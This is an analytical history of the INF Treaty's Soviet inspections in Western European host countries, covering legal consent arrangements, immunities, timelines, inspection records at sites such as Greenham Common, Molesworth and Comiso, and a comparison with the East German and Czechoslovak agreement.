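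The host had to issue visas, valid for at least two years, to everyone on the approved lists, which could contain up to 200 inspectors and 200 aircrew. Team members therefore had permission to enter before they took off, and the host could not use visas to decide on each visit separately.

### Between each host and Moscow

The British-Soviet exchange, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991), follows the Dutch pattern of granting inspection rights in return for a Soviet guarantee. Foreign Secretary Geoffrey Howe asked that the Soviet Union and its officials "strictly comply" with the protocol in everything they did on British territory and in British airspace. He added that British law would remain in force except where the protocol specifically provided otherwise. The ambassador gave the guarantee in reply, and the agreement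 ran for the 13 years in which the treaty allowed inspections.

The Soviet promise to respect British law came from the protocol's rule that inspectors must respect local laws and stay out of the host country's internal affairs. Because of the notes, an inspector who broke that rule would have broken Soviet promises to both Britain and the United States.

The notes do not mention the Basing Country Agreement, so Moscow never accepted the powers that the hosts had obtained in it. In practice, Moscow's commitments under the protocol covered most of those powers. For example, the agreement let Britain choose the road from the airport to the base, and Moscow had agreed in the protocol that the in-country escort would control the inspectors' movements. If a Soviet team leader objected to the British route, the American escort had the right to overrule him.

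The notes also did not require Moscow to tell London that a team was coming. Britain depended on Washington for that news.

### What the hosts could control

A host country could object to a listed inspector only because of a crime or an expulsion. The text did not require a conviction, but suspicion that the inspector worked for Soviet intelligence was not enough.

The United States could reject any Soviet inspector assigned to live beside the factory in Utah, but like the host countries, it could reject a visiting inspector only over a crime or an expulsion. Its grounds were slightly wider than any one host's because they covered offenses in, and expulsions from, all the basing countries. This gave Britain some protection in the case that worried McNair-Wilson, an inspector whom another NATO country had expelled for spying. If Belgium had expelled him, it could have objected, and the United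 States would then have had to keep him off the list. Because one list covered all the countries, he could not have come to Greenham Common either. An expulsion by France would not have counted because France was not a basing country.

If a host objected to a person, the last sentence of Article IV(1) required the United States to use its right under the protocol to stop that person from serving. The US Defense Department's web copy of the agreement omits this sentence, so a reader relying on it could conclude that the United States did not have to act on a host's objection. The copy also dates the agreement to December 1997, ten years late.

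The hosts had more power over inspectors who misbehaved after arriving. Under Article VI(4), the host decided whether an inspector had violated the conditions for inspections on its territory. If it notified the United States of a violation, the United States had to tell the Soviet Union that the inspector was disqualified. The agreement gave the United States no right to reject the host's judgment. The protocol then required the Soviet Union to strike the inspector from the list at once and take him out of the country.

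McNair-Wilson had also asked about an inspector caught photographing something outside the inspection areas at Greenham Common. The protocol allowed only the escort to use the cameras, so the inspector would have broken the rules whatever he had photographed, and Britain could have had him removed. Mellor's assurance about removals, recorded in Hansard, was therefore roughly right for misconduct but too broad for inspectors who had done nothing wrong.

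Hosts could also examine the team's equipment jointly with the Americans. The protocol allowed measuring devices, portable scales, radiation detectors, cameras and any other equipment the superpowers agreed on. The hosts had no vote on that list and could only check whether an item could do something unrelated to the inspection, such as recording radio signals. If the examination showed that an item was unrelated to the inspection, it stayed locked up at the airport until the team left.

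The host had to consult the United States about transport to the site, but could choose the route on its own. Britain could use this power to keep inspectors away from its nuclear weapons establishment at Aldermaston, about 10 km east of Greenham Common. The host also had to help the team arrive on time, so it could not use the choice of route to delay them.

The host could observe the visit directly through the escort, which the agreement defined as officials chosen by the United States, "one or more of whom may be nominated" by the host. This wording does not make entirely clear whether the United States could turn down a nominee. The State Department told the Senate that a host would have the right to representation, which suggests that the United States did not expect to refuse. After the inspection, the host could also ask the United States for a briefing.

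The hosts' veto over changes to the inspection rules, in Article VI(7), applied only to amendments. Under the protocol's final paragraph, the superpowers could agree on measures to improve how the protocol worked, and these "shall not be deemed amendments to the Treaty". The two governments could probably have approved a new measuring device this way without asking the hosts.

The State Department assured the Senate that such measures would be technical and would leave the basic obligations unchanged. Under Article I(4), a host also did not have to accept new duties without its consent. The hosts were therefore well protected against new obligations, such as admitting inspectors to another base, but less protected against changes in how inspectors carried out visits the hosts had already agreed to.

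### Immunity and its limits

The annex gave inspectors and aircrew much of the protection that diplomats have under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The police could not arrest or detain them. They were immune from criminal prosecution and from most civil lawsuits, and did not have to give evidence in court. Their papers and aircraft were inviolable, so the host's officials could not search the aircraft without permission. The protection applied in full from landing to departure, and after that covered only what they had done as part of their official work.

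The Soviet Union could end an inspector's immunity early by explicitly waiving it, if it thought that immunity would obstruct justice and that a waiver would not harm the treaty. Under Article IV(4), the host could also stop recognizing the immunity of an inspector who had broken the rules if the Soviet Union failed to remove him.

Suppose an inspector at Greenham Common had assaulted a British driver. The police could not have arrested him. Britain would have told Washington, which would have told Moscow to withdraw him. Moscow could have waived his immunity so that a British court could try him, but it did not have to. If it neither waived his immunity nor withdrew him, Britain could have stopped recognizing him as an inspector, and the police could then have arrested him. More likely, he would have flown home without a trial, as a diplomat would.

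The customs rules were harder to enforce. Inspectors could bring in personal belongings duty-free, but not prohibited goods or anything that broke quarantine rules. Mellor's answer that there was no power of search was clearly right about the inspectors themselves and their papers. It is uncertain whether a British officer could have opened an inspector's suitcase, because the annex did not mention suitcases and did not include the ordinary diplomatic rule that lets customs officers open a diplomat's luggage on serious suspicion.

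McNair-Wilson asked what would happen if a Soviet crew brought a dog and it ran out of the aircraft. Britain then had strict quarantine laws to keep out rabies. Officials could not have boarded the plane to look for the dog, but bringing it into the country would still have been illegal, and Britain could have asked for the crew member responsible to be removed.

### One inspection of RAF Molesworth, hour by hour

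To illustrate the deadlines, suppose that a Soviet aircraft lands at Greenham Common at noon on a Tuesday, after a four-hour flight, for a short-notice inspection. The team leader names RAF Molesworth, about 125 km away in a straight line, as early as the protocol allows, and the drive there takes three hours. Washington passes the flight plan to London as soon as it receives the plan, but every other step takes the full time allowed.

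| Time | What happens | What the British government knows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 p.m. | Moscow notifies Washington, 16 hours before landing; Washington must tell London immediately | The airport, the arrival time and the names of the team and crew, but not the site |
| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | Moscow sends the flight plan, six hours before takeoff | The aircraft type and its route |
| Tuesday, 3:30 a.m. | British approval of the flight is due, 90 minutes after London received the plan | No change |
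| Tuesday, noon | The aircraft lands; the escort meets it and the equipment check can begin | What equipment the team has brought |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | The leader names Molesworth, four hours after landing | The site, if a British official is in the escort |
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | The United States must have stopped missiles and launchers from leaving Molesworth | No change |
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | Washington must have told London the site, one hour before the team leaves | The site's name and coordinates |
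| Tuesday, 10 p.m. | The team leaves by road | The route, which Britain may choose |
| Wednesday, 1 a.m. | The team arrives, nine hours after the leader named the site | No change |
| Wednesday, 2 a.m. | The inspection begins after an hour of briefings | No change |
| Thursday, 2 a.m. | The first 24 hours end; the escort agrees to eight more | That there is an extension |
| Thursday, 10 a.m. | The inspection ends | That it has ended; a briefing is available on request |
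| Thursday, 2 p.m. | The team finishes its paperwork and leaves the site | No change |
| Friday, 5 p.m. | The team must have left Britain, 24 hours after returning to Greenham Common | That the team has gone |

The first message did not name the site, but the only two possibilities in Britain were Molesworth and Greenham Common itself. The leader could have waited until noon on Wednesday, 24 hours after landing, to say which one he wanted to see.

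The United States had to ensure that the flight was approved at least three hours before takeoff, which in this example meant by 5 a.m. Britain's 90 minutes for approving it fell within that deadline, so if Britain replied at 3:30 a.m., the United States had another 90 minutes to sort out any problem. Britain could change the route if necessary, but it could not simply refuse, because the agreement said that it "shall provide" approval.

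Between 4 and 9 p.m. on Tuesday, the Americans knew the team was going to Molesworth but did not yet have to tell the British government. A British official in the escort could have heard the team leader name the site and telephoned London during that time. A host country that had nominated no one to the escort might have learned the destination only an hour before the team set off.

At Molesworth, unless the base had already closed, the escort had to tell the leader of the Soviet inspection team how many missiles and launchers were there and give him a diagram of their locations. The inspectors could guard the exits and check any vehicle, building or container large enough to hold a cruise missile, which was about half a meter in diameter, but they could not take a missile apart.

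The team leader then wrote a factual report in English and Russian. The Soviet Union and the United States each kept a copy, but the protocol did not provide one for Britain. The protocol also barred inspectors from revealing what they had learned without permission from the Soviet Union, the inspecting party. Britain could not give or refuse that permission, even for information about a base in Cambridgeshire.

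In this example, the Soviet team spends 77 hours in Britain for an inspection of up to 32 hours. If the leader had waited the full 24 hours before naming the site, the visit could have lasted 97 hours.

### If a host had refused

The weakest point in these arrangements was that a host might change its mind. Neither the Basing Country Agreement nor the British-Soviet notes had a clause on what would happen if a host refused entry or withdrew its consent, and neither provided for a court or arbitrator to settle disputes.

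Both agreements ran for 13 years, with no provision for leaving early. Either superpower, however, could withdraw from the INF Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. On paper, then, Britain had less freedom to stop Soviet inspections than the United States had to leave the treaty that required them.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) recognizes that states consent freely to treaties and must then keep them. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give a year's notice. The fixed 13-year term suggests that the hosts had no such right. A change of government or a parliamentary vote would not have released them either, because Article 27 bars a state from using its domestic law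 to justify breaking a treaty.

Belgium was a partial exception. While it had not completed its approval, it applied the Basing Country Agreement provisionally. During that time, it could have stopped under Article 25 by telling the other governments that it did not intend to become a party, which gave it an easier legal way out than the other hosts had.

A host would have had a better case for refusing inspectors if the Soviet Union had broken its promises first. If Moscow had refused to withdraw an inspector whom Britain had caught spying, Britain could have excluded him, because it had agreed only to inspections that followed the protocol. If the breach was serious enough, Britain might also have suspended the notes. But its separate promise to the United States would still have applied, so turning away every later team would have been hard to justify.

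Now suppose that the Dutch government had refused to clear a Soviet flight to Schiphol because of an unrelated quarrel with Moscow. That single refusal would have broken three promises:

- **The Netherlands to the United States:** the Basing Country Agreement required it to approve the flight and help the team reach Woensdrecht.
- **The Netherlands to the Soviet Union:** the notes had granted Moscow the inspection rights in the protocol.
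- **The United States to the Soviet Union:** Article XI gave Moscow the right to inspect in basing countries.

The notes therefore gave the Soviet Union a claim against the host country as well as against the United States. They did not change the superpowers' obligations to each other, so the United States could not argue that the Dutch promise had replaced its own.

One of two possible American defenses would have been that Moscow knew its access depended on the hosts. In the protocol, the Soviet Union "takes note" of American assurances that the hosts had agreed to inspections. But Article XI did not make Moscow's right to inspect in basing countries conditional on those assurances. The State Department had also told the Senate that a party would violate the treaty if it delayed an inspection by failing to complete the preliminary steps. Those steps included issuing visas, which in Western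 Europe only the hosts could do.

The other possible defense was force majeure, an event beyond a state's control that makes it impossible to carry out an obligation. Under the protocol, such an event canceled an inspection. The defense would probably have failed for a Dutch refusal, which was outside American control but was an obvious risk, and the United States had promised access despite it. Force majeure better fits an event such as a storm that closed every usable airport.

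Moscow had weak remedies against the host. It could have protested, but suspending the notes would have made little sense, because its main promise in them was that its inspectors would follow the rules, and its direct claim to enter the country came from the same notes.

The Soviet Union had more leverage over the United States. It could have convened the Special Verification Commission, where the two superpowers discussed compliance, but the commission could not impose a decision and the host countries had no seat on it. If Moscow considered the breach serious enough, it could have suspended some American inspections in the Soviet Union or, as a last resort, left the treaty. Both steps would have hurt the United States more than the Netherlands, so Washington had a strong reason to pressure the host.

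The consequences also depended on the type of inspection. If a host's delay prevented the team from arriving within nine hours, Moscow could go ahead late or cancel the visit without losing one of its yearly short-notice inspections. The ban on moving missiles out of the site stayed in force until the team arrived, however late. Refusing a close-out inspection was potentially more serious, because a base could count as closed after 60 days without an inspection. A host that kept inspectors out for that long could have deprived Moscow of that visit, though Moscow could still have asked to see the former base under its short-notice quota.

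We cannot tell from the texts how the governments would have behaved in such a dispute, or how they behaved on ordinary visits. Britain had the right to examine Soviet equipment, but its officials may have looked closely or let the cases through with little scrutiny. The Americans had deadlines for telling London about Molesworth, but they may have done so at once or waited until the last permitted hour.

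## What the inspection records show

The inspections in Western Europe seem to have gone smoothly. Soviet teams visited all twelve sites in the summer of 1988. They confirmed the closure of one site, Woensdrecht, on that first visit and the closure of the other eleven on later visits. They kept the right to make short-notice visits until 2001. American, Soviet, British and Italian officials all described the visits as satisfactory, and none reported that a host had turned a team away or expelled an inspector.

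Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. The fullest account is *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* by Harahan, OSIA's staff historian. The agency's director, Roland Lajoie, started the project in 1989, and US officials reviewed the manuscript before approving it in 1993. OSIA called its own INF inspection work flawless in a mid-1990s brochure, *A New Era in Arms Control*.

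There are still reasons to take the accounts seriously. OSIA's history covers a bitter US-Soviet dispute at a Soviet missile plant in March 1989, so the agency did not leave out all trouble. If Soviet inspectors had found extra missiles at a US base, Moscow would have had strong reason to publicize it. British members of Parliament also kept asking about the visits, and a serious incident at Greenham Common would have been hard to hide from them.

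### Preparing for the first teams

OSIA chose its escort teams in the spring of 1988, and they practiced in mock inspections in April and May, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the official history. Each team had a chief, a deputy, linguists and missile specialists. Richter writes that the mock inspections took place in the host countries as well as in the United States.

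The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* gives the best description of a rehearsal, at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. Pentagon officials took American and Soviet reporters there to watch in June 1988. When a Soviet reporter asked where the nuclear warheads were, the colonel who managed the Pershing program said that the treaty did not cover warheads and he did not have to discuss them.

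Escorts in Europe needed to know the treaty's limits just as well. In the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*, Lajoie recalled struggling to find the words to set the right tone. He wanted inspectors and escorts to be polite but firm, and to treat their work as a specific job under one treaty rather than a clash between two world systems.

OSIA's escorts worked from their field office in Frankfurt and covered five points of entry: Frankfurt, Brussels, Rome, Schiphol near Amsterdam, and Greenham Common. With as little as 16 hours' warning, a team might have to get from Frankfurt to Rome before the Soviet aircraft arrived and then arrange the onward journey to Sicily.

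American inspectors on their way to Moscow also gathered in Frankfurt to collect their equipment and final instructions. The US Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow during the 60 days of baseline inspections. West Germany therefore hosted a staging post for American inspections of the Soviet Union as well as six sites open to Soviet inspectors. Lajoie explains in *The INF Treaty* that OSIA set up the staging post after coordinating with the German government, because teams flying from the United States each time might have missed the treaty's deadlines.

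Each host country also needed a contact point that could receive messages day and night, and officials who could join an escort at short notice. Richter reports that the hosts created new units in their armed forces and in their defense and foreign ministries to handle these duties. He considers the burden on the hosts considerable.

Washington and the hosts did not fully agree about the escorts. According to Lajoie, the Dutch, Belgians, Germans, British and Italians each had a slightly different idea of what "full escort" meant. The British interpreted it broadly, and Ian Stewart, a defense minister, told Parliament on 28 June 1988 that Britain would escort the inspectors throughout their stay (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 June 1988 vol 136 cc224-5W*). The Basing Country Agreement guaranteed only that a host could nominate one or more of the escorts.

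Lajoie wanted a single American approach to a bilateral treaty, but he also had to respect the hosts' sovereignty, so he settled for one that was consistent but not identical everywhere. This took a lot of coordination in the spring of 1988, which he thought proved worthwhile once the inspections began. On every visit, the American team chief remained the US government's official interpreter of the treaty.

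The two superpowers also simplified the flights. A special flight into the Soviet Union usually took up to 30 days to clear through diplomatic channels. For the inspection flights, they agreed on standard air routes, standing clearances and permanent call signs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also dropped the normal requirement that a pilot or navigator from the receiving country be on board. The hosts still had to approve each Soviet flight plan within 90 minutes. It probably helped that the Soviet Union had already named the three types of aircraft its teams would use.

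### The first summer

Soviet inspectors started work in Western Europe on 4 July 1988, at Wüschheim and Schwäbisch Gmünd in West Germany. The Los Angeles Times reported that 19 Soviet team members arrived at Rhein-Main, the US air base outside Frankfurt. That is about the right number for two inspections by teams of up to ten.

By the end of July, Soviet teams had carried out 13 inspections in the United States and Western Europe. By 18 August they had checked 26 of the 31 US sites, according to the deputy head of the Soviet inspection center. They finished by the 29 August deadline, having inspected all twelve sites in the five host countries.

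Comiso in Sicily was among the last bases inspected. Reports from the Soviet news agency TASS, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *JPRS Report—Arms Control* (1988), covered the visit. TASS announced the team's arrival on 24 August, and the inspectors reached the base on 26 August. They finished within the basic 24 hours, without asking for an extension, and flew home on 28 August.

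The team leader, G. Komogortsev, said that the missiles, launchers and other equipment at Comiso matched the American figures. TASS put the number of missiles at 112, four more than the United States had declared for November 1987. Each launcher carried four missiles, and the inspectors were checking data updated to June 1988, so the base may have received four more in between. Alternatively, TASS may have printed the wrong figure.

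Italian officials had a visible part in the visit. A foreign ministry representative spoke at the farewell ceremony, and Komogortsev thanked the foreign and defense ministries for their help. Host-country officials appear much less in the American record. For example, OSIA's account of the later close-out inspections at Molesworth and Florennes names the senior American escort, Colonel John Fer, but no British or Belgian official.

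People in the town of Comiso were already arguing about what would happen to the base. The Communist mayor, Salvatore Zago, wanted a civilian airport, and Foreign Minister Giulio Andreotti supported a proposal for an international laser center. An Italian military representative told reporters that the defense ministry would keep the site. Italy could decide, but under any of these plans the site would have been subject to short-notice inspections until 2001.

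The baseline inspections were a fairly easy test. The Americans had months to prepare, knew that inspectors would come to every site, and had declared the numbers themselves. Even so, a serious mismatch at one base could have stopped the treaty in its first summer, and neither side reported one.

### Closing the twelve sites

The bases closed in roughly the reverse order of their readiness, starting with those that the US Air Force had not finished filling.

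| Sites | When they closed |
|---|---|
| Woensdrecht | Summer 1988; the baseline visit also served as the close-out |
| Molesworth | Declared closed in December 1988; inspected on 19 January 1989 |
| Florennes | Last missile left on 13 December 1988; inspected on 10 March 1989 |
| Gosselies, Wüschheim, Waldheide-Neckarsulm | Between June and December 1990 |
| Greenham Common, Comiso, Schwäbisch Gmünd, Neu-Ulm, Weilerbach, Hausen | Between December 1990 and May 1991 |

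The dates come from Richter and from chapters of the official history kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Neither source lists Comiso among the sites closed by December 1990, but the United States declared every remaining site closed by the end of May 1991, so Comiso must have closed in the six months between. Some of its missiles had left much earlier. Richter cites a West German foreign ministry note that the United States had withdrawn 64 cruise missiles from Belgium, Italy and Britain by the end of 1988, and Comiso was the only missile site in Italy.

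No US site closed between June 1989 and May 1990. Richter explains that the three Pershing II bases in West Germany stayed active to keep the two sides' remaining warheads in balance. The United States then had to close 24 sites in the third year, nine of them in Western Europe. It announced some of the closures so late that Soviet inspectors were still confirming them in the summer of 1991, after the three-year deadline for eliminating the missiles.

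The On-Site Inspection Agency's published totals differ slightly. The official history gives 31 Soviet baseline inspections and 31 close-outs at US sites worldwide, while the agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives 34 and 27. The combined totals, 62 and 61, are close, which suggests that the agency classified a few visits differently. The most likely cause is the five visits that served as both baseline and close-out inspections.

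At Hausen, near Frankfurt, the Americans kept cutting up Pershing II launchers until 16 April 1991. Lajoie says that this saved them from flying the launchers to the United States in large transport aircraft, and that they sold the scrap. They took the missiles home because burning rocket fuel or draining fuel tanks in Europe might have raised environmental concerns among the allies. The hosts' interests influenced where the United States destroyed its weapons, even though the treaty's elimination rules were a matter between the superpowers.

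### The British record

Britain's record is the easiest to follow because members of Parliament requested it. In Hansard's *HC Deb 28 November 1990 vol 181 c444W* (1990), Archie Hamilton, a defense minister, listed eight Soviet inspections in five visits. The table follows his list, except for the month of the first visit.

| Dates | Greenham Common | Molesworth |
|---|---|---|
| 19–22 July 1988 | Baseline | Baseline |
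| 30 October–2 November 1988 | None | Short-notice |
| 18–20 January 1989 | Short-notice | Close-out |
| 16–18 August 1989 | Short-notice | None |
| 23–25 May 1990 | Short-notice | Short-notice |

Hamilton's list dates the first visit to 19–22 August 1988, but the month must be wrong. In February 1989 he had given the same days in July, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1989 vol 146 c671W* (1989). The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) also reported on 20 July that a Soviet official, Vyacheslav Lebedev, had landed at Greenham Common with 19 other inspectors. Hamilton's two answers also differ by a day on when the second visit began, and there is no similar evidence to settle that.

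When Lebedev arrived in Britain, he told reporters that the inspections had shown that both superpowers were strictly carrying out the treaty. His team had not yet counted the missiles there, so he must have been judging by earlier inspections elsewhere.

The inspections demanded little of a host country. Britain received two short-notice inspections in the first treaty year and three in the second, though the treaty allowed ten in each. The Soviet Union also saved travel by combining inspections. In January 1989, it confirmed the closure of Molesworth and made a short-notice inspection of Greenham Common on the same trip.

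A Soviet team returned to the empty base at Molesworth in May 1990, 16 months after confirming that it had closed. Another team inspected both bases on 28 May 1991, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 06 June 1991 vol 192 cc291-2W* (1991). This brought the British total to at least ten inspections in six visits.

According to the same answer, carrying out the treaty had cost Britain less than £40,000 since June 1988, on top of the Ministry of Defence's normal operating costs. That averages less than £4,000 for each of the ten inspections.

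The figure understates the full cost because it leaves out whatever the United States paid and the ministry's normal spending, which presumably included the pay of British officers who would have been on duty anyway. In July 1988 a member of Parliament had asked what share the Americans would bear. Stewart gave no number and referred him to the Basing Country Agreement, as recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1988 vol 137 c50W* (1988). Still, the British figure shows that a host with two sites could take part very cheaply when the Americans did most of the work.

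The other hosts could not easily have budgeted for short-notice inspections. The Belgian government explained in its bill, printed by the Chamber of Representatives, that the quota covered all US sites together, so nobody could estimate how many would take place in Belgium.

### Looking for trouble

The hosts could object to inspectors with a criminal record or a past expulsion, but the accounts describe no host doing so. They also mention no equipment that a host or the Americans locked up at an airport. The few surviving details concern luggage, punctuality and spying.

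Mellor had told the Commons that Britain would have no power to search the inspectors. But Lajoie wrote that Soviet inspectors in the United States and Western Europe had fewer privileges than diplomats, which made their baggage "subject to search". Customs and immigration officers in Washington and San Francisco routinely searched all of it. He did not describe what officers did at Brussels or Rome, so practice in the host countries may have been less strict.

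Teams had to reach a site within nine hours, so late arrivals were the most likely everyday problem. During the baseline period, five US Air Force flights for inspection and escort teams worldwide did not go as scheduled. The Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure* reports that the United States still moved every Soviet team within the time limit. Distances in Western Europe were also comparatively short, and a team that chose to inspect Greenham Common had already landed there.

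Protesters had camped outside Greenham Common since 1981, but they opposed the missiles and had little reason to obstruct inspectors checking on the removal. Neither the Los Angeles Times report on the inspectors' arrival nor Hamilton's answers mention a clash.

Harahan reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about spying by Soviet inspectors on American bases, and that this was one reason for placing OSIA in the Defense Department. The director of the FBI chose the OSIA deputy director responsible for counterintelligence. No published account describes an inspector caught spying in a host country, but this is weak evidence, since governments often keep such cases secret.

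Private companies also had secrets to protect. The SABCA aircraft plant at Gosselies was the only privately owned site in Western Europe, and the accounts give little more than the approximate date of its closure. A comparable visit in the United States is better documented. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Martin Marietta held mock inspections for months and briefed more than 4,000 employees on security and the treaty before Soviet inspectors came to its plant in Middle River, Maryland, in August 1988. The inspection went ahead without incident.

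### The X-ray dispute at Votkinsk

The most serious dispute over inspections took place on Soviet territory and involved no host country. At Votkinsk in the Urals, American inspectors lived beside a factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The second stages of the two missiles were within six inches of being identical, according to Lajoie, so the Americans wanted to be sure no SS-20 left the factory disguised as an SS-25.

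At first the American inspectors measured the railcars and the missile canisters inside them, and could have a canister opened eight times a year. They also planned to install CargoScan, an X-ray machine that would let them see through the railcar, the canister and part of the missile. They wanted to rule out that the factory was hiding SS-20s inside sleeves made to look like SS-25s. Lajoie admitted that this was not the most likely way to cheat at the one Soviet site where 30 Americans were permanently stationed.

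In February 1989 Soviet officials raised concerns about how the scanner stored its images on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate it together, and whether it was safe. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan three railcars carrying missile stages, because the two sides had not yet agreed that the equipment was ready. The Americans could inspect them only by eye and by hand.

US Secretary of State James Baker complained formally to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of meetings, the experts agreed on technical and operating steps that addressed the Soviet concerns without changing the treaty. The dispute ended on 9 March, and Richter reports no further problems with the monitoring there.

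This kind of inspection was harder than any in Western Europe. The machine was permanently installed, and it could produce images of a missile that the Soviet Union was allowed to keep and presumably wanted to keep secret. Soviet inspectors at Florennes or Comiso came for about a day with simple tools to count missiles that the Americans were about to destroy. Inspections in the host countries may have gone well in large part because they demanded little.

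The United States and the Soviet Union could also settle the dispute at Votkinsk between themselves. If the Soviet Union had wanted to install an X-ray machine at Gosselies, the Belgian government would probably have had questions about radiation safety, and perhaps about images of SABCA's other work. No such three-sided negotiation took place, so we don't know how long one would have taken.

### Inspections of empty bases

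From June 1991, short-notice inspections in Western Europe had only one purpose, which was to confirm that the former missile sites were still closed. The Soviet Union and later Russia did not let this right lapse. OSIA's status report counts 105 short-notice inspections of US sites by June 1994, at home and abroad. This is exactly the quota for the first six treaty years:

3 × 20 + 3 × 15 = 60 + 45 = 105.

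The United States also used all 105 of its own quota inspections. The wish to use the full quota may explain the timing of two of the British visits, in May 1990 and May 1991. Both took place in the last nine days of a treaty year, just before a new quota began.

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the six new states with former INF sites on their territory took its place in the treaty: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan. Russia seems to have taken over the inspections in the West. OSIA describes the teams it escorted as Soviet or Russian, and Richter writes that the European hosts were still helping to escort Russian teams in 2001.

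According to the On-Site Inspection Agency, the break-up of the Soviet Union did not disrupt inspections. The main change was that American teams gained new points of entry in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The five Western European hosts had each given their consent in notes exchanged with the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. A reluctant government could have used this to reopen the terms, but there is no sign that any of the five tried.

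*Pages 11-13 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023) summarizes British Ministry of Defence papers that include notice of an inspection by a team from the former Soviet Union. The papers probably date from between 1992 and 1994, because they also discuss efforts to get Ukraine to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The team was due to land at RAF Alconbury instead of Greenham Common, so Britain had apparently changed its point of entry. It might then inspect Greenham Common, Molesworth or both. Both bases had lost their missiles by 1991, but the writer was still informing the prime minister of the inspection.

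Germany's armed forces counted 74 inspections at twelve former INF sites between 1989 and 1998, most of them before June 1991. This total is not directly comparable with the British one because it covers both American missile sites and the former Soviet sites that Germany contained after unification in October 1990. Inspections ended on 31 May 2001. Eleven of the twelve sites eventually passed into civilian use.

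### Situations that never arose

No host is known to have refused or obstructed an inspection. This fits the view that the two layers of consent worked, but the hosts also had little reason to object. The inspectors were verifying the removal of weapons that many of the hosts' voters had opposed, relations between Moscow and the West were improving, and the bases were American. The inspections might have gone differently if a host had been quarreling with Moscow in 1989, or if the inspectors had wanted to see something the host itself valued.

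The arrangements also never had to deal with a suspected violation in Western Europe. Inspectors recorded facts, and their governments decided whether the other side had complied. If a Soviet team at Neu-Ulm had found one more Pershing II than declared, it could have asked the escort for an explanation, requested a photograph and noted the problem in its report. The US and Soviet governments would then have had to argue about a missile on German soil. None of the accounts mentions a discrepancy in a host country that led to such a dispute.

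In 2014, 13 years after the last inspections, the United States and Russia began accusing each other of violating the treaty. Richter points out that by then they had no jointly gathered data to clear up the accusations. The dispute ended the treaty, with the United States withdrawing on 2 August 2019.

No host had to decide whether to open a site that was not on the list. Lajoie stressed that the treaty did not allow inspections anywhere at any time. His teams could say with great certainty what was happening at declared sites, but for everything else the United States depended mainly on satellites and other intelligence, which he considered far more important. The same limit applied to Soviet inspectors in Western Europe. If Moscow had suspected that the Americans were hiding cruise missiles at an undeclared air base in England, it could have raised the matter with Washington, but neither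 the treaty nor Moscow's notes with Britain gave it the right to inspect the base.

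## Comparison with East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the CFE Treaty

The Soviet Union also kept missiles covered by the INF Treaty on allied soil, in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. American inspectors needed those countries' consent, just as Soviet inspectors needed Belgium's. Comparing the two arrangements helps show which features of the western one mattered. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of November 1990, which limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons from the Atlantic to the Urals, used a third design, in which the host countries were themselves parties.

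### The eastern agreement

Richter counts 107 Soviet missiles at six bases in East Germany and 39 at one base in Czechoslovakia, all with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km. These seven bases made up about 5% of the roughly 130 Soviet sites open to inspection. The five western hosts had twelve of the 31 American sites, or 39%, including every base with deployed missiles. The treaty therefore depended much more on the consent of host countries in the west than in the east.

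Foreign ministers Oskar Fischer of East Germany, Eduard Shevardnadze of the Soviet Union and Bohuslav Chňoupek of Czechoslovakia signed the eastern agreement in Berlin on 11 December 1987, the same day as the western signing in Brussels. The text, published in the Gesetzblatt as *Abkommen zwischen der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik, der Union der Sozialistischen Sowjetrepubliken* (1989), closely follows the western agreement and also has seven articles and an annex.

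| Subject | Western agreement | Eastern agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Inspections may take place on the hosts' territory | The same |
| Host law | Applies unless the host has agreed otherwise | Applies, but cannot reduce the inspectors' immunities |
| Duties under the INF Treaty | Only those the host has expressly accepted | Only those the host accepts directly in the agreement |
| Protection of the host | The United States uses its treaty rights if the host asks | The Soviet Union takes the "necessary measures" if the host asks |
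| Changes to inspection rules | Washington needs the consent of hosts directly affected | Moscow needs the consent of hosts directly affected |
| Inspectors who break the rules | The host decides and Washington tells Moscow | The host decides and Moscow tells Washington |
| Duration | 13 years | As long as inspections continue in the host countries |

East Germany and Czechoslovakia were in no position to bargain hard, yet Moscow gave them nearly the same veto over rule changes and promise to protect their interests that Washington gave the western hosts. This weakens the argument that the western hosts won these clauses through their influence on Washington. The texts alone don't show whether the western hosts won the clauses first and Moscow copied them so that its allies would look equally sovereign, or whether the superpowers shared a draft from the start.

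The agreements differ most clearly in how long they lasted. The western agreement's 13-year term matched the period in which the INF Treaty allowed inspections, so on the original timetable both agreements would have ended together. If the superpowers had stopped inspections after five years, the eastern agreement would have lapsed, but the western one would have stayed in force with no inspections left to regulate.

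If the superpowers had instead extended inspections to 2010, the western hosts would have had to consent again. The eastern agreement would have continued under its own terms, though its clause on rule changes would probably have required Moscow to get the eastern hosts' consent to the extension. The western hosts had slightly firmer protection, but the superpowers never tested the difference.

The annex, printed in Gesetzblatt (1989), gave American inspectors the same basic immunities as Soviet inspectors had in the west. It also kept a paragraph on abuse that the western drafters had dropped. If East Germany thought an American inspector had misused his immunity, it could consult the Soviet Union to establish the facts and prevent a repeat. The Soviet Union would then have had to raise the matter with Washington.

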